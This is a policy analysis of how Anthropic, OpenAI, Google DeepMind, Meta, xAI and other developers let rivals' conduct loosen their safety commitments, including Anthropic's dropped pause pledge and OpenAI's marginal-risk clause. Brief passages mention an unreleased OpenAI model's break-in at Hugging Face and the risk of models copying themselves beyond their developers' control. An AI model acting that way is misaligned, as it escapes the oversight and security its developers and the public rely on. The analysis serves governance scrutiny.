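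Version 3.0 reduced but did not remove the pressure on Anthropic when it judges whether a model is highly capable. Anthropic still makes that judgment itself, and the result can still lead to a delay or an outside review.

The old policy also had successes. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks in the areas it cares most about, such as chemical and biological weapons, better than they would without something very like the RSP. This required good classifiers, but engineers also had to build them into the products and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and partners who sold the models on their own platforms had to run the classifiers too. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal backed by Anthropic's leadership made it harder for them to neglect the work.

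The results for security were mixed. Some staff thought the ASL-3 standard required protection even against sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, while others thought it required much less. When Anthropic turned to the next level, ASL-4, the urgency disappeared. The goals were so daunting that Anthropic seemed to have to choose between long shots that would probably waste resources and small improvements made in the hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

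Karnofsky concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He also thinks the old policy worked mostly through the embarrassment of missing a public goal, and less through the threat to stop training. If so, the Frontier Safety Roadmap could work nearly as well without that threat, though he calls this "very much an open question". It is encouraging that Anthropic finished the jailbreak-finding system early, after describing its confidence in reaching that goal as only moderate. But one research project is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat goals that would delay a profitable release.

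### Was the pledge ever as firm as it sounded?

Many of the angriest reactions were about trust. Anthropic opened version 2.2 of the policy with a public promise that it would neither train nor release a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards, but put the exception in a footnote twelve pages into the main text. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Another wrote that people had made career decisions that relied on the promise to pause.

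Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get this impression and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He wishes the original policy hadn't given it. But he maintains that Anthropic could always revise the policy, that his own writing had generally discussed escape clauses, and that the aim was never a substantial voluntary pause. He suspects there is some truth in the complaints about broken promises, though he is surprised at how few specifics he has seen about who promised what to whom.

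Commenters distinguished between reserving the right to improve a policy as the company learns and promising to keep it only if others adopt something similar. The first commenter had heard Anthropic's employees talk about making such improvements, but never about making the policy depend on what others did. One defender of the old policy said its text had been very clear about when Anthropic would pause. Someone replied that the text had left out the condition that turned out to matter most, whether Anthropic's leadership still thought pausing was a good idea. Karnofsky denies that the company can revise its policy at will, noting that he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year to get it.

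The documents partly support both sides. Anthropic had disclosed a competitor exception in a footnote, so critics can't fairly say that the pledge was unconditional on paper. But Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of using the exception, before any rival had created the situation the footnote described. That would have surprised even someone who had read the footnote closely. It also meant that the duties attached to the exception, to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case to the US government, never took effect.

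Some observers were not surprised. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who said he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the "tiniest credence" in the policy, and asked others to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A reader asked where he had called it that beforehand. Williams and Freund were also less troubled than most, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. They still fault Anthropic for failing to correct the impression that its commitment was binding, and think its new promises may be less credible as a result.

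### Will other companies copy the change?

Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so Williams and Freund worry that other developers will cite version 3.0 as a reason to weaken their pledges without adding anything like its Risk Reports or Roadmap.

Karnofsky hopes that other companies will adopt similar policies. He doesn't believe that any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of a safety policy, so he sees little harm in their admitting this. In his view, a company that promised to pause only to look good would drop the promise as soon as it became hard to keep, which would discredit safety policies in general. He also thinks that waiting until the last moment to change the pledge would have sent a worse signal, because rivals would have learned that a company can scrap its commitments once they become inconvenient.

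His answer holds only if the pledges had no effect, which is hard to reconcile with his own account of how public goals work. If embarrassment can push a company to build better classifiers, it could also make a company hesitate before breaking a promise to pause, even if it eventually broke it. But Anthropic's revision can't have started the trend. GovAI's researchers had found references to competitors' risk in at least six frameworks by October 2025, four months before version 3.0.

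### Should Anthropic have lobbied harder?

If competition keeps any one company from being careful alone, the obvious remedy is a law that binds all of them. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic did less to secure such a law than its own reasoning called for, though they recognise that the political climate made this difficult. On LessWrong, the criticism was harsher. Karnofsky had written that "We can't leave this up to the companies", and one commenter wished that this had been more prominent than a single sentence two-thirds of the way through a long post. Another objected to treating political will as outside developers' control, arguing that frontier developers help to create it and that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, should say publicly that a pause is possible and desirable.

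A defender replied that the new policy was itself a contribution, because Anthropic was publishing its risks, setting out what the whole industry would need to do and helping to create a market for outside reviewers. Karnofsky has observed that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry down, and he expects them to require practices that companies already follow much sooner than practices that no company follows. This supports developing practices that others can copy, but it doesn't explain why a company would keep quiet about the stronger rules it believes are necessary. Karnofsky wants companies to keep recommending those rules.

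Anthropic became more active later in the year, and the argument shifted to what it was asking for. In October, safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*) found the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing", given how many state laws it would have overridden. In November, Amodei published, under his own name, a set of principles for legislation (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

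### How GovAI's researchers changed their minds

Williams and Freund first reacted to version 3.0 rather negatively, mainly because dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it closely. As they see it, Anthropic had three options once it could no longer provide the safeguards it had promised. It could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't, or drop the pledge, explain why, and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

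They also value what Anthropic added. Its Risk Reports explain why the company decided to go ahead, and they cover some models it uses only internally, which can be dangerous before any release. When they wrote in March 2026, no other frontier developer was doing this in a structured way. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match better ones.

But the case against the second option also applies to version 3.0. Anthropic can still justify a decision on the grounds that its marginal risk is small, and it has the same reason as before to underestimate that risk. The difference is that such a justification can now require extra disclosure and approval.

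Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else without giving up much. It could have guaranteed minimum staffing or funding for its Roadmap goals, or required the Board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level. They write that whether the revision does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond. They also note that, with the old pledge gone, it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

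## When may OpenAI loosen its safeguards because of a rival?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also find that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI added this clause (section 4.3, "Marginal risk") in the framework's second version, in April 2025. Anthropic dropped a clause of this kind in February 2026.

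### What triggers the clause

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), refers to a rival that "releases a high-risk system", but Section 4.3 of the framework covers a rival that might "develop or release" one, so a model that a rival only uses internally can count too. The difference is probably small in practice, because OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the situation "has occurred", and it will seldom have good evidence about a rival's unreleased models. But the rival could supply that evidence itself. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models, and if Anthropic admitted to weak safeguards in a report, OpenAI could cite it as grounds for reducing its own safeguards.

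The rival's system must have High or Critical capability in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A model with High capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, for example by giving novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability opens a new route, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

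### Which safeguards OpenAI could lower

OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only in the area where the rival has been careless. For example, a rival's hacking model without safeguards would not justify weakening OpenAI's protection against biological weapons.

Within an area, the clause is broad because Section 4.3 exempts none of the safeguards required for High models from reduction. OpenAI requires security controls for these models in all three areas. In biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release. In cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's wishes) before large-scale internal use. OpenAI sometimes lists "safeguards" and "security controls" separately, but in the section that follows it uses "safeguards" for both.

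The effect on Critical models is less clear. OpenAI's default is to halt their further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It had not done so in April 2025. Section 4.3 mentions Critical systems but allows OpenAI to adjust only "the level of safeguards" it requires. If a halt doesn't count as a safeguard, it stays in place whatever rivals do. But OpenAI could read the clause as permission to set a lower Critical standard, which would end the halt sooner.

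A rival's unprotected High model could satisfy the trigger even if OpenAI's own model were Critical, because the clause also does not require the two companies' models to be equally dangerous. OpenAI would then have to rely on its assessment of overall risk to rule out reducing its safeguards.

### Who checks the conditions?

Section 4.3 has no procedure of its own, so OpenAI's usual rules presumably apply. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, then decides. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without the group. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's Board can review decisions and demand reports, and the Board can reverse a decision, but the leadership doesn't need prior approval from either.

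It is also unclear who would now do the groundwork. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

**Confirming the rival's conduct.** OpenAI has to establish both that the rival's model is dangerous and that its safeguards are weaker than OpenAI's. Williams and colleagues point out that it could easily get either wrong. Rivals' published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests, so OpenAI could overestimate how dangerous the model is. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret, and a model's behaviour doesn't reveal all of them, so OpenAI could underestimate the rival's safeguards. Both mistakes would make OpenAI more likely to loosen its own. Collaborating on evaluations, as companies have occasionally done, would help. Outsiders could test a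 rival's released model, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the evidence behind its confirmation.

**Overall risk.** OpenAI itself judges whether loosening its safeguards would cause a "meaningful" increase in overall risk, and it doesn't define "meaningful". The size of the increase depends heavily on how attackers behave. Suppose 10 people try to misuse a rival's model and 100 try to misuse OpenAI's. If the rival's safeguards fail against 40% of them and OpenAI's against 5%, 4 + 5 = 9 attackers succeed. If OpenAI let its failure rate rise to 39%, its safeguards would still be more protective than the rival's, but 4 + 39 = 43 attackers would succeed.

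If attackers instead always chose the model with the weakest safeguards, all 110 would already be using the rival's model, 44 would succeed, and OpenAI's reduction would make no difference. An outsider would need to know which case is closer to the truth, and even OpenAI may not know. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may summarise or redact it.

**Public acknowledgement** is the easiest condition for outsiders to check if OpenAI complies, but they might not notice if it lowered a safeguard without an announcement. OpenAI doesn't commit to naming the rival or listing the safeguards it is reducing.

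**Staying more protective.** OpenAI promises to share information supporting its claim that its safeguards are still more protective than the rival's, but doesn't say with whom. The comparison could be difficult even with full information, because one company may protect better against theft and the other against jailbreaks. If the rival weakened its safeguards again, this condition would allow OpenAI to weaken its own further, and only the condition on overall risk could prevent that. OpenAI may ask outside experts to test its safeguards or give an opinion, but it doesn't have to.

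### A less visible route

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using section 4.3. Before a deployment, the Safety Advisory Group must judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Section 4.2 lists what the group should consider, including "the baseline risk from other deployments". To estimate that risk, the group reviews other companies' deployed models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards.

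This wording is narrower in that it counts only deployed models, but it lacks the conditions in section 4.3. The group could conclude that a modest set of safeguards is sufficient partly because a rival's model is already available. OpenAI could treat that as an ordinary application of its standard, so it would not have to announce an adjustment or show that it was more protective than the rival. OpenAI may intend section 4.3 to govern every case in which a rival's conduct leads it to accept weaker safeguards, but it doesn't say so. If section 4.3 doesn't cover all such cases, the public promises in the clause are worth much less.

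### How the clause compares with Anthropic's

| | OpenAI, section 4.3 | Anthropic, Appendix A |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Lowers safeguards that OpenAI otherwise requires | Determines whether Anthropic has a duty to delay |
| Relevant rivals | One that has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Any that has a highly capable model or will soon develop one |
| Areas | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Automated AI research, for the promises to delay |
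| If the facts are unclear | The safeguards stay | No duty to delay |
| Minimum standard | More protective than the rival | Anthropic's own plans, including its ASL-3 protections |
| Check on the decision | Public acknowledgement | Board and LTBT approval of the Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role |

Suppose a rival is a month away from finishing a dangerous model. Being in the lead could no longer oblige Anthropic to delay, because Anthropic counts models that rivals will soon develop. OpenAI's requirements would stay the same, since nothing has yet "occurred". If the rival then finished the model and protected it well, OpenAI would still have no grounds for reducing its requirements. Anthropic might have to delay until its protections matched the rival's, provided that all other relevant rivals were safe too.

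On paper, then, OpenAI's clause is stricter about when a rival's conduct matters. Its default at the Critical level is also stricter than Anthropic's, because the duty to halt doesn't depend on OpenAI having a lead. But for AI research, that duty applies later. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a superhuman research agent, or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold involves a doubling of the pace of progress. The two companies use different baselines, but a fivefold acceleration is more extreme.

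Anthropic has the stronger internal check. Its executives need approval from two bodies if they rely heavily on marginal risk, whereas OpenAI's executives only have to announce their adjustments under section 4.3. They must announce even small ones, which would let outsiders object but wouldn't give anyone the power to refuse. OpenAI also has no equivalent of the duty in Anthropic's old footnote to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government for regulation.

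### Reactions in 2025

Press coverage made the clause look worse than it was. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival "had already released a similar model". They left out the requirement that the rival's safeguards be weaker and OpenAI's remain stronger. When covering criticism of the clause, they quoted the announcement's sentence introducing it but not the conditions that follow.

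Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the sentence foreshadowed such a race and showed that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Neither, as quoted, discussed whether the conditions would prevent one. Better wording can't settle their doubts about whether OpenAI would keep to any condition that became a burden.

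Two bloggers who reviewed the framework in detail viewed the clause more favorably, although they disliked much of the rest. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz argued that the clause creates good incentives if companies can agree on what is dangerous. A company that recklessly releases a model would know that its competitors could follow, so it would gain less by going first. OpenAI would also draw attention to the other company's irresponsibility.

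He still thought the clause would be easy to use as an excuse, especially if the rival's model was well behind OpenAI's. He added that OpenAI might be wise to keep its precautions anyway, for selfish reasons. He proposed two changes. First, OpenAI should have to name the rival and explain what it is doing wrong. Second, the last condition should also require that OpenAI's model be no more capable than the rival's and that its protections include everything the rival does and more, with a trusted third party as the judge. Otherwise, two companies could each claim that the other was reckless. These changes would also address the case where a High model is used to justify weaker protection for a Critical one.

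### The best defence of the clause

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, called the section "good" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but he thought a promise to announce the change and share supporting information was better than none. He also thought the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

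The defence doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI. A company under pressure can always weaken its safeguards, by revising its framework or by interpreting a vague standard generously. If the framework includes an official way to weaken them under certain conditions, the company may use it and tell the public. Stein-Perlman considered OpenAI's standard for High models extremely vague and doubted that the framework as a whole could constrain the company.

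But that vagueness also weakens the defence. OpenAI has little reason to announce an embarrassing adjustment under section 4.3 if it can reach the same result by deciding that its safeguards are sufficient. The clause would be most useful in a framework with precise requirements, where a company couldn't lower its safeguards without visibly breaking a rule.

### Where the clause stands now

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It contains no competitor clause. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Rivals could still influence this decision indirectly, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable and draws on market analyses and "insights from other deployed models" when it assesses risk.

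Section 4.3 remained in effect because the new document didn't replace the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But if OpenAI reduced its safeguards under that section, it would still have to keep its commitments in the governance framework, including finding the remaining risk acceptable. If it added a competitor clause to the governance framework and the change was material, it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

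OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision to an unreleased OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to signs that another model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the revision would bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, but did not mention marginal risk or rivals' safeguards.

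In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but the revision came too late. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed Astra at that level under the existing thresholds in *Path to Astra* (2026). It justified the planned release by the strength of its own safeguards, without citing a rival's conduct.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the April 2025 clause seems to remain in force. In late September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for its new practices. OpenAI wants to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, ideally a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are under control. If it keeps the April 2025 clause in the new version, it will have to decide whether a rival's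 carelessness can also excuse gaps in the safety documentation for a training run.

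## How do Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other developers treat rivals' conduct?

Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, may accept weaker safeguards because a rival's are weak, but it attaches fewer conditions and doesn't promise to tell the public. Meta and Amazon measure at least some risks against what people could do without their models, which can have the same effect even though it doesn't mention competitors. xAI has no competitor clause, and several leading Chinese companies have published no full framework.

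### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. In July it was still the latest version on the company's web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

Google begins by warning that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. Google's adoption of them would be effective "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This claim about effectiveness doesn't by itself release Google from any duty, but two later provisions give it more leeway when rivals are careless.

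One clause covers the release of models that people could misuse, for example to build weapons, hack computers or manipulate the public. If such a model crosses a capability threshold, Google must judge that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing it. Google may consider how capable and how well protected other publicly available models are. It reasons that if they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

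This is a loosening clause, though Google presents it as one consideration among several. It is closer to OpenAI's general list of things to consider before deployment than to the formal procedure in OpenAI's section 4.3. Google doesn't have to confirm rigorously that the rival is careless. It gives the example of a rival whose safeguards are less effective than its own, but doesn't promise to keep its own more effective. The clause is narrower than OpenAI's in that it counts only publicly available models.

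The other provision concerns security. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each threshold, based on RAND's five-level scale:

- **Level 2+** for models that cross a misuse threshold. This is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state.
- **Level 3** for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress.
- **Level 4** for models that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

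Google raised the first of these from plain level 2 in April. But it may adjust a recommended level if its model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security, because better security would achieve little. It may also accept a lower level that it considers adequate, for example because its measures are at least as strong as those protecting similarly capable or risky models. If developers protect those models to different degrees, the wording doesn't specify which one's security Google has to match.

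The security provision may matter more than the one about releases, because Google's security standard also applies to further development, while its safeguards against misuse are a condition only for releasing a model outside the company. If Google has trained a model that crosses the hacking threshold but protects it only at level 2, it should normally improve its security before developing the model further. But if a rival offers an equally capable model with level 2 security, Google could decide that level 2 is enough and continue development.

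The argument for this is reasonable when the danger is theft, because a criminal group that can steal a rival's model gains little from stealing an equivalent one from Google. But Google also wants its security to stop a model from copying itself to computers outside the company's control, and a rival's poor security doesn't make such copying less likely. A footnote nevertheless extends the same exceptions to models that automate AI research, which is where Google raises the danger of self-copying.

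Google is more careful about taking rivals into account when it decides how to deploy those models. Its list of deployment considerations for them leaves out other companies' models, which fits the view of Williams and colleagues that the risks of losing control add up across developers. Anthropic does almost the reverse, since its promises to delay depend on rivals only for automated AI research. However, Google's list is not exhaustive, so it could still consider rivals.

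Google writes that level 4 security may have "substantial innovation costs" and "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Here Google comes close to admitting that it doesn't want to bear those costs alone. Level 4 is also only a recommendation, which Google can depart from.

Google leaves the decision to release a model to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't identify. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the update an improvement overall but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgment. Google aims to inform governments if a model that has crossed one of its main thresholds poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. But if it decided that the model added little risk because a rival's was just as dangerous, it might see nothing to report. It has no duty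 to tell the public that it relied on a rival's conduct, or to improve its safeguards when a rival's are better.

### How a definition of risk can do the same work

A company can let rivals affect its duties without a competitor clause by defining risk counterfactually, so that a model counts as dangerous only if it enables something that would not otherwise happen. If a rival's model already enables it, the new model may never cross the threshold.

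The clearest example is the first version of Meta's framework, which reserved its "critical" rating for a model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe (Meta, 2025). Meta defined this to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". The framework also covered only "net new" outcomes, which people couldn't already bring about with existing tools and resources.

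In a hypothetical trial, teams with little training attempt a harmless stand-in for making a biological weapon. Of every 100 teams, 5 succeed with textbooks and the internet, 40 with a rival's publicly available model, and 43 with Meta's new model. Meta's model therefore adds 38 percentage points over textbooks and the internet, and 3 over the rival's model.

Under the 2025 definition, Meta's model would not be critical, because plenty of teams could succeed without it. It might not even reach the next rating down, "high", which required "significant uplift". Meta measured uplift, the extra help a model gives, against control groups that could use existing AI models. If the model did not reach "high", Meta could have released it even though 43 out of 100 teams succeeded with it.

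The rival could make the same argument. With both models on the market, the scenario would still occur if either one disappeared, so neither model uniquely enables it, yet an attacker needs only one of them. The order of release also matters. When the rival tested its model, nobody else had a similar one, so it would have measured an uplift of 35 points. A strict duty would have applied to the rival but not to the second company, even though the second company's model is slightly more dangerous.

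OpenAI's explicit clause would at least require it to announce that it was lowering its safeguards. A company that uses a counterfactual threshold has nothing to announce, because it was never required to have the stronger safeguards. Outsiders would have to look at how the company designed its tests to find out that a rival was the reason.

A rival's safeguards can still affect the measured uplift, depending on how the company runs the trial. If the control group uses a well-protected rival product as ordinary customers do, the product will refuse many dangerous requests and the group will do worse. Meta typically tests its own model without safeguards at this stage, so the measured uplift could be large. But if the rival has published its weights, the control group could use a version that never refuses, and the uplift would shrink.

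The choice of baseline therefore matters, and the biological weapons thresholds that METR quotes in its survey show that companies choose different ones. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021 and Google with a world without generative AI, so a rival's new release can't change either threshold. Amazon's baseline is whatever research and tools are publicly available. Microsoft, Magic and G42 name no baseline in their thresholds, which leaves the choice to whoever runs the tests.

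Under Google's fixed baseline, rivals' conduct can't change whether a Google model crosses a misuse threshold, but it can still affect which safeguards Google then considers sufficient.

Similar reasoning can also exclude a whole category of risk from a framework. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* examines why companies include only some kinds of risk. Meta applies its "net new" criterion when choosing which risks to include, so in 2025 it could in principle have excluded an outcome because of an existing AI tool, before testing anything.

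### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta replaced this framework on 7 April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which removed much of the counterfactual test. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. Meta defines substantially contributing as being "a material factor in a given outcome". A model can be a material factor even if another model would have served just as well.

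Meta also changed what it means by "net new". It now asks whether people could bring about the outcome with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". In the invented trial, only 5 of the 100 teams succeeded without AI, so the outcome would stay within the framework however many companies released dangerous models. Several of the new hacking scenarios use a similar comparison. In 2025, Meta asked whether a model made certain attacks much cheaper than black-market services, whose prices could fall as criminals adopted rivals' models. It now compares the attacks' cost and time with what would be feasible without frontier AI.

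Meta also closed a gap in its framework's scope. Its 2025 glossary defined frontier AI as models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", although Meta wrote "match or exceed" elsewhere. Under the glossary's definition, a model that only equalled a rival's best might have fallen outside the framework. The new version automatically covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever rivals have built. It also covers a model trained with less computation if it is likely to be as advanced as one Meta has already found dangerous.

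Rivals can still influence the result in two places. Meta still defines an uplift study as one whose control group may use "existing AI models". If Meta relied on such a study in the invented trial, it would see an uplift of 3 points and might conclude that its model made no substantial contribution. But Meta also uses other evidence, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get dangerous help from the model) and comparisons with human experts, whose performance doesn't depend on what a rival has released.

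Meta also kept the phrase "uniquely enable" in part of its definition of a critical model. A model whose deployment could substantially contribute to a catastrophe is at least "high", so Meta must reduce the risk before deploying it. If the model could uniquely enable the catastrophe, and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment, the model is critical and Meta must also restrict further development. If a rival has an equivalent model, Meta's might therefore stay in the lower category. This is less certain than it was in 2025, because Meta dropped the sentence about scenarios that would not occur without its model. A model can also become critical because continued development alone could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, and that test involves no comparison with rivals.

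Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the company's new framework "more rigorous". That is fair about the thresholds, since more models should reach them. But the consequences sound weaker. Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" for critical models, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk ones. The practical difference may be smaller than the labels suggest, because the old framework also let Meta go ahead once it had reduced the risk enough.

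Meta is clearer than Google about who decides. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk rating, and either can approve a deployment or require more safeguards, though the Chief AI Officer oversees the process. Meta also promises to publish a report with each major release, justifying the rating and giving test results for comparable models. Readers could use these results to see whether a rival's model had influenced the rating, unless Meta redacted them.

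Meta may re-evaluate its safeguards as "industry practices evolve", which could lead it to strengthen or relax them. It doesn't promise to match a rival's better safeguards.

### xAI and the meaning of silence

A framework without a competitor clause could be very strict, requiring the company to meet its standards whatever its rivals do, or so vague that the company doesn't need an exception. xAI's framework was a mixture of the two and has since become vaguer.

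In the December 2025 version of its framework, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit was very generous, but a rival's conduct couldn't change either one.

xAI had two exceptions that relied on comparisons, though neither mentioned competitors. Its models could answer otherwise restricted requests if the information was "already readily and easily available, including by an internet search". xAI presumably had search engines in mind, but the wording could also cover information that a rival's chatbot gives out. xAI also thought that the benefits of a release might sometimes outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark. It gave the example of giving trusted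 users a model with dangerous hacking abilities, if this would help defenders more than attackers or reduce the overall number of catastrophes.

The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 omits both exceptions and the two numbers. xAI (2026) now commits to proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable", a condition that covers development as well as release and use. In December 2025, METR did not count xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development, so on paper xAI has taken on a broader duty.

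The wording is unconditional, but xAI doesn't publish the level of risk it considers acceptable. It refers to risk tiers and safety margins without giving their values. It also gathers "market analysis" and forecasts of general trends for its risk assessments, so information about rivals could affect its judgment. The framework doesn't prohibit xAI from deciding that a risk is acceptable because a competitor's model already poses it.

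The old limit of 1 in 20 would have been easier to enforce. An outsider with access to the test could have checked whether a model met the limit, and xAI would have needed one of its exceptions to release a model that didn't. Now an outsider would first have to find out what xAI means by "acceptable". xAI promises to document its assessments but doesn't promise to publish them, and it doesn't say who makes the final decision.

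### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon are among the six developers that Williams and colleagues found referring to competitors' risk. At Amazon, that risk could matter through the thresholds that METR quotes. A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives a non-expert enough help to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, and if that help is a material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The threshold for hacking contains the same comparison.

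Some of Amazon's thresholds compare a model with existing tools, such as internet search. If "tools" means only things like search engines and textbooks, rivals' models don't affect these thresholds. If the word includes publicly available AI models, each dangerous release by a rival makes the thresholds harder to reach. Amazon's threshold for automated AI research doesn't use this comparison. A model crosses it by replacing human researchers and fully automating the development of models that pose severe risks, even if a rival's model can already do the same.

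Microsoft's thresholds are less explicit. A "high" rating for weapons requires "meaningful uplift", for example to someone with a science education who wants to make a known weapon, but Microsoft doesn't specify what that person would have without the model. A model that only repeats publicly available information counts as low-risk. For autonomy, a model is high-risk if it can complete a range of general tasks that would take a person several days. A competitor can't change how long a task takes a person, so this threshold should stay where it is as the frontier advances.

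Microsoft and Amazon also differ in what they would do if they couldn't make a dangerous model safe. METR found that both frameworks include conditions for halting deployment, but only Microsoft's includes conditions for halting development. A rival's influence on Amazon's thresholds would therefore mainly affect which safeguards Amazon applies and whether it releases a model.

### Chinese developers

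Several leading Chinese companies have no competitor clause because they have no full framework. At the end of 2025, METR listed Zhipu AI, 01.AI and Minimax among the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing one. In July 2026, Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud still lacked a full framework.

Shanghai AI Lab has a framework, but Williams and colleagues didn't name it among the six developers that referred to competitors' risk. They wrote "at least six", so the omission doesn't prove that the lab ignores rivals.

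A company without a safety framework can still affect what other developers are committed to do. For example, Anthropic promises to delay when all relevant rivals are safe, but that promise is unlikely to apply if such a company has a highly capable model and keeps its safeguards secret.

If such a company published the weights of a model as capable as the best American ones, anyone could download it, and security against theft would no longer protect it. Google could then argue that strong security for an equally capable model of its own had little benefit. Google's framework sets no minimum for the security level it recommends.

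### The clauses compared

The entry for Anthropic is based on version 3.4 of its policy, the latest listed in METR's *Published company policies*. The entries for Microsoft and Amazon cover only their capability thresholds.

| Developer | Trigger | What may change | Conditions | Who decides | Is the public told? | Can it raise safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival has or will soon have a highly capable model, or has a better safeguard | The duty to delay, and the safeguards Anthropic aims for | Delay requires clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all relevant rivals are safe | Executives, plus the Board and LTBT if marginal risk plays a major role | In a Risk Report, in some cases | Yes |
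| OpenAI | A rival has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Required safeguards in the same area | Confirm the facts, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, stay more protective | CEO or someone the CEO designates | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | A comparable public model has weaker safeguards or security | Safeguards against misuse, and security levels | Google finds the remaining risk acceptable or its security adequate | An unnamed governance function | No duty | No |
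| Meta | No explicit clause, but rivals' models can reduce measured uplift | The model's risk rating | None specific to rivals | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Published reports justify the rating | No promise |
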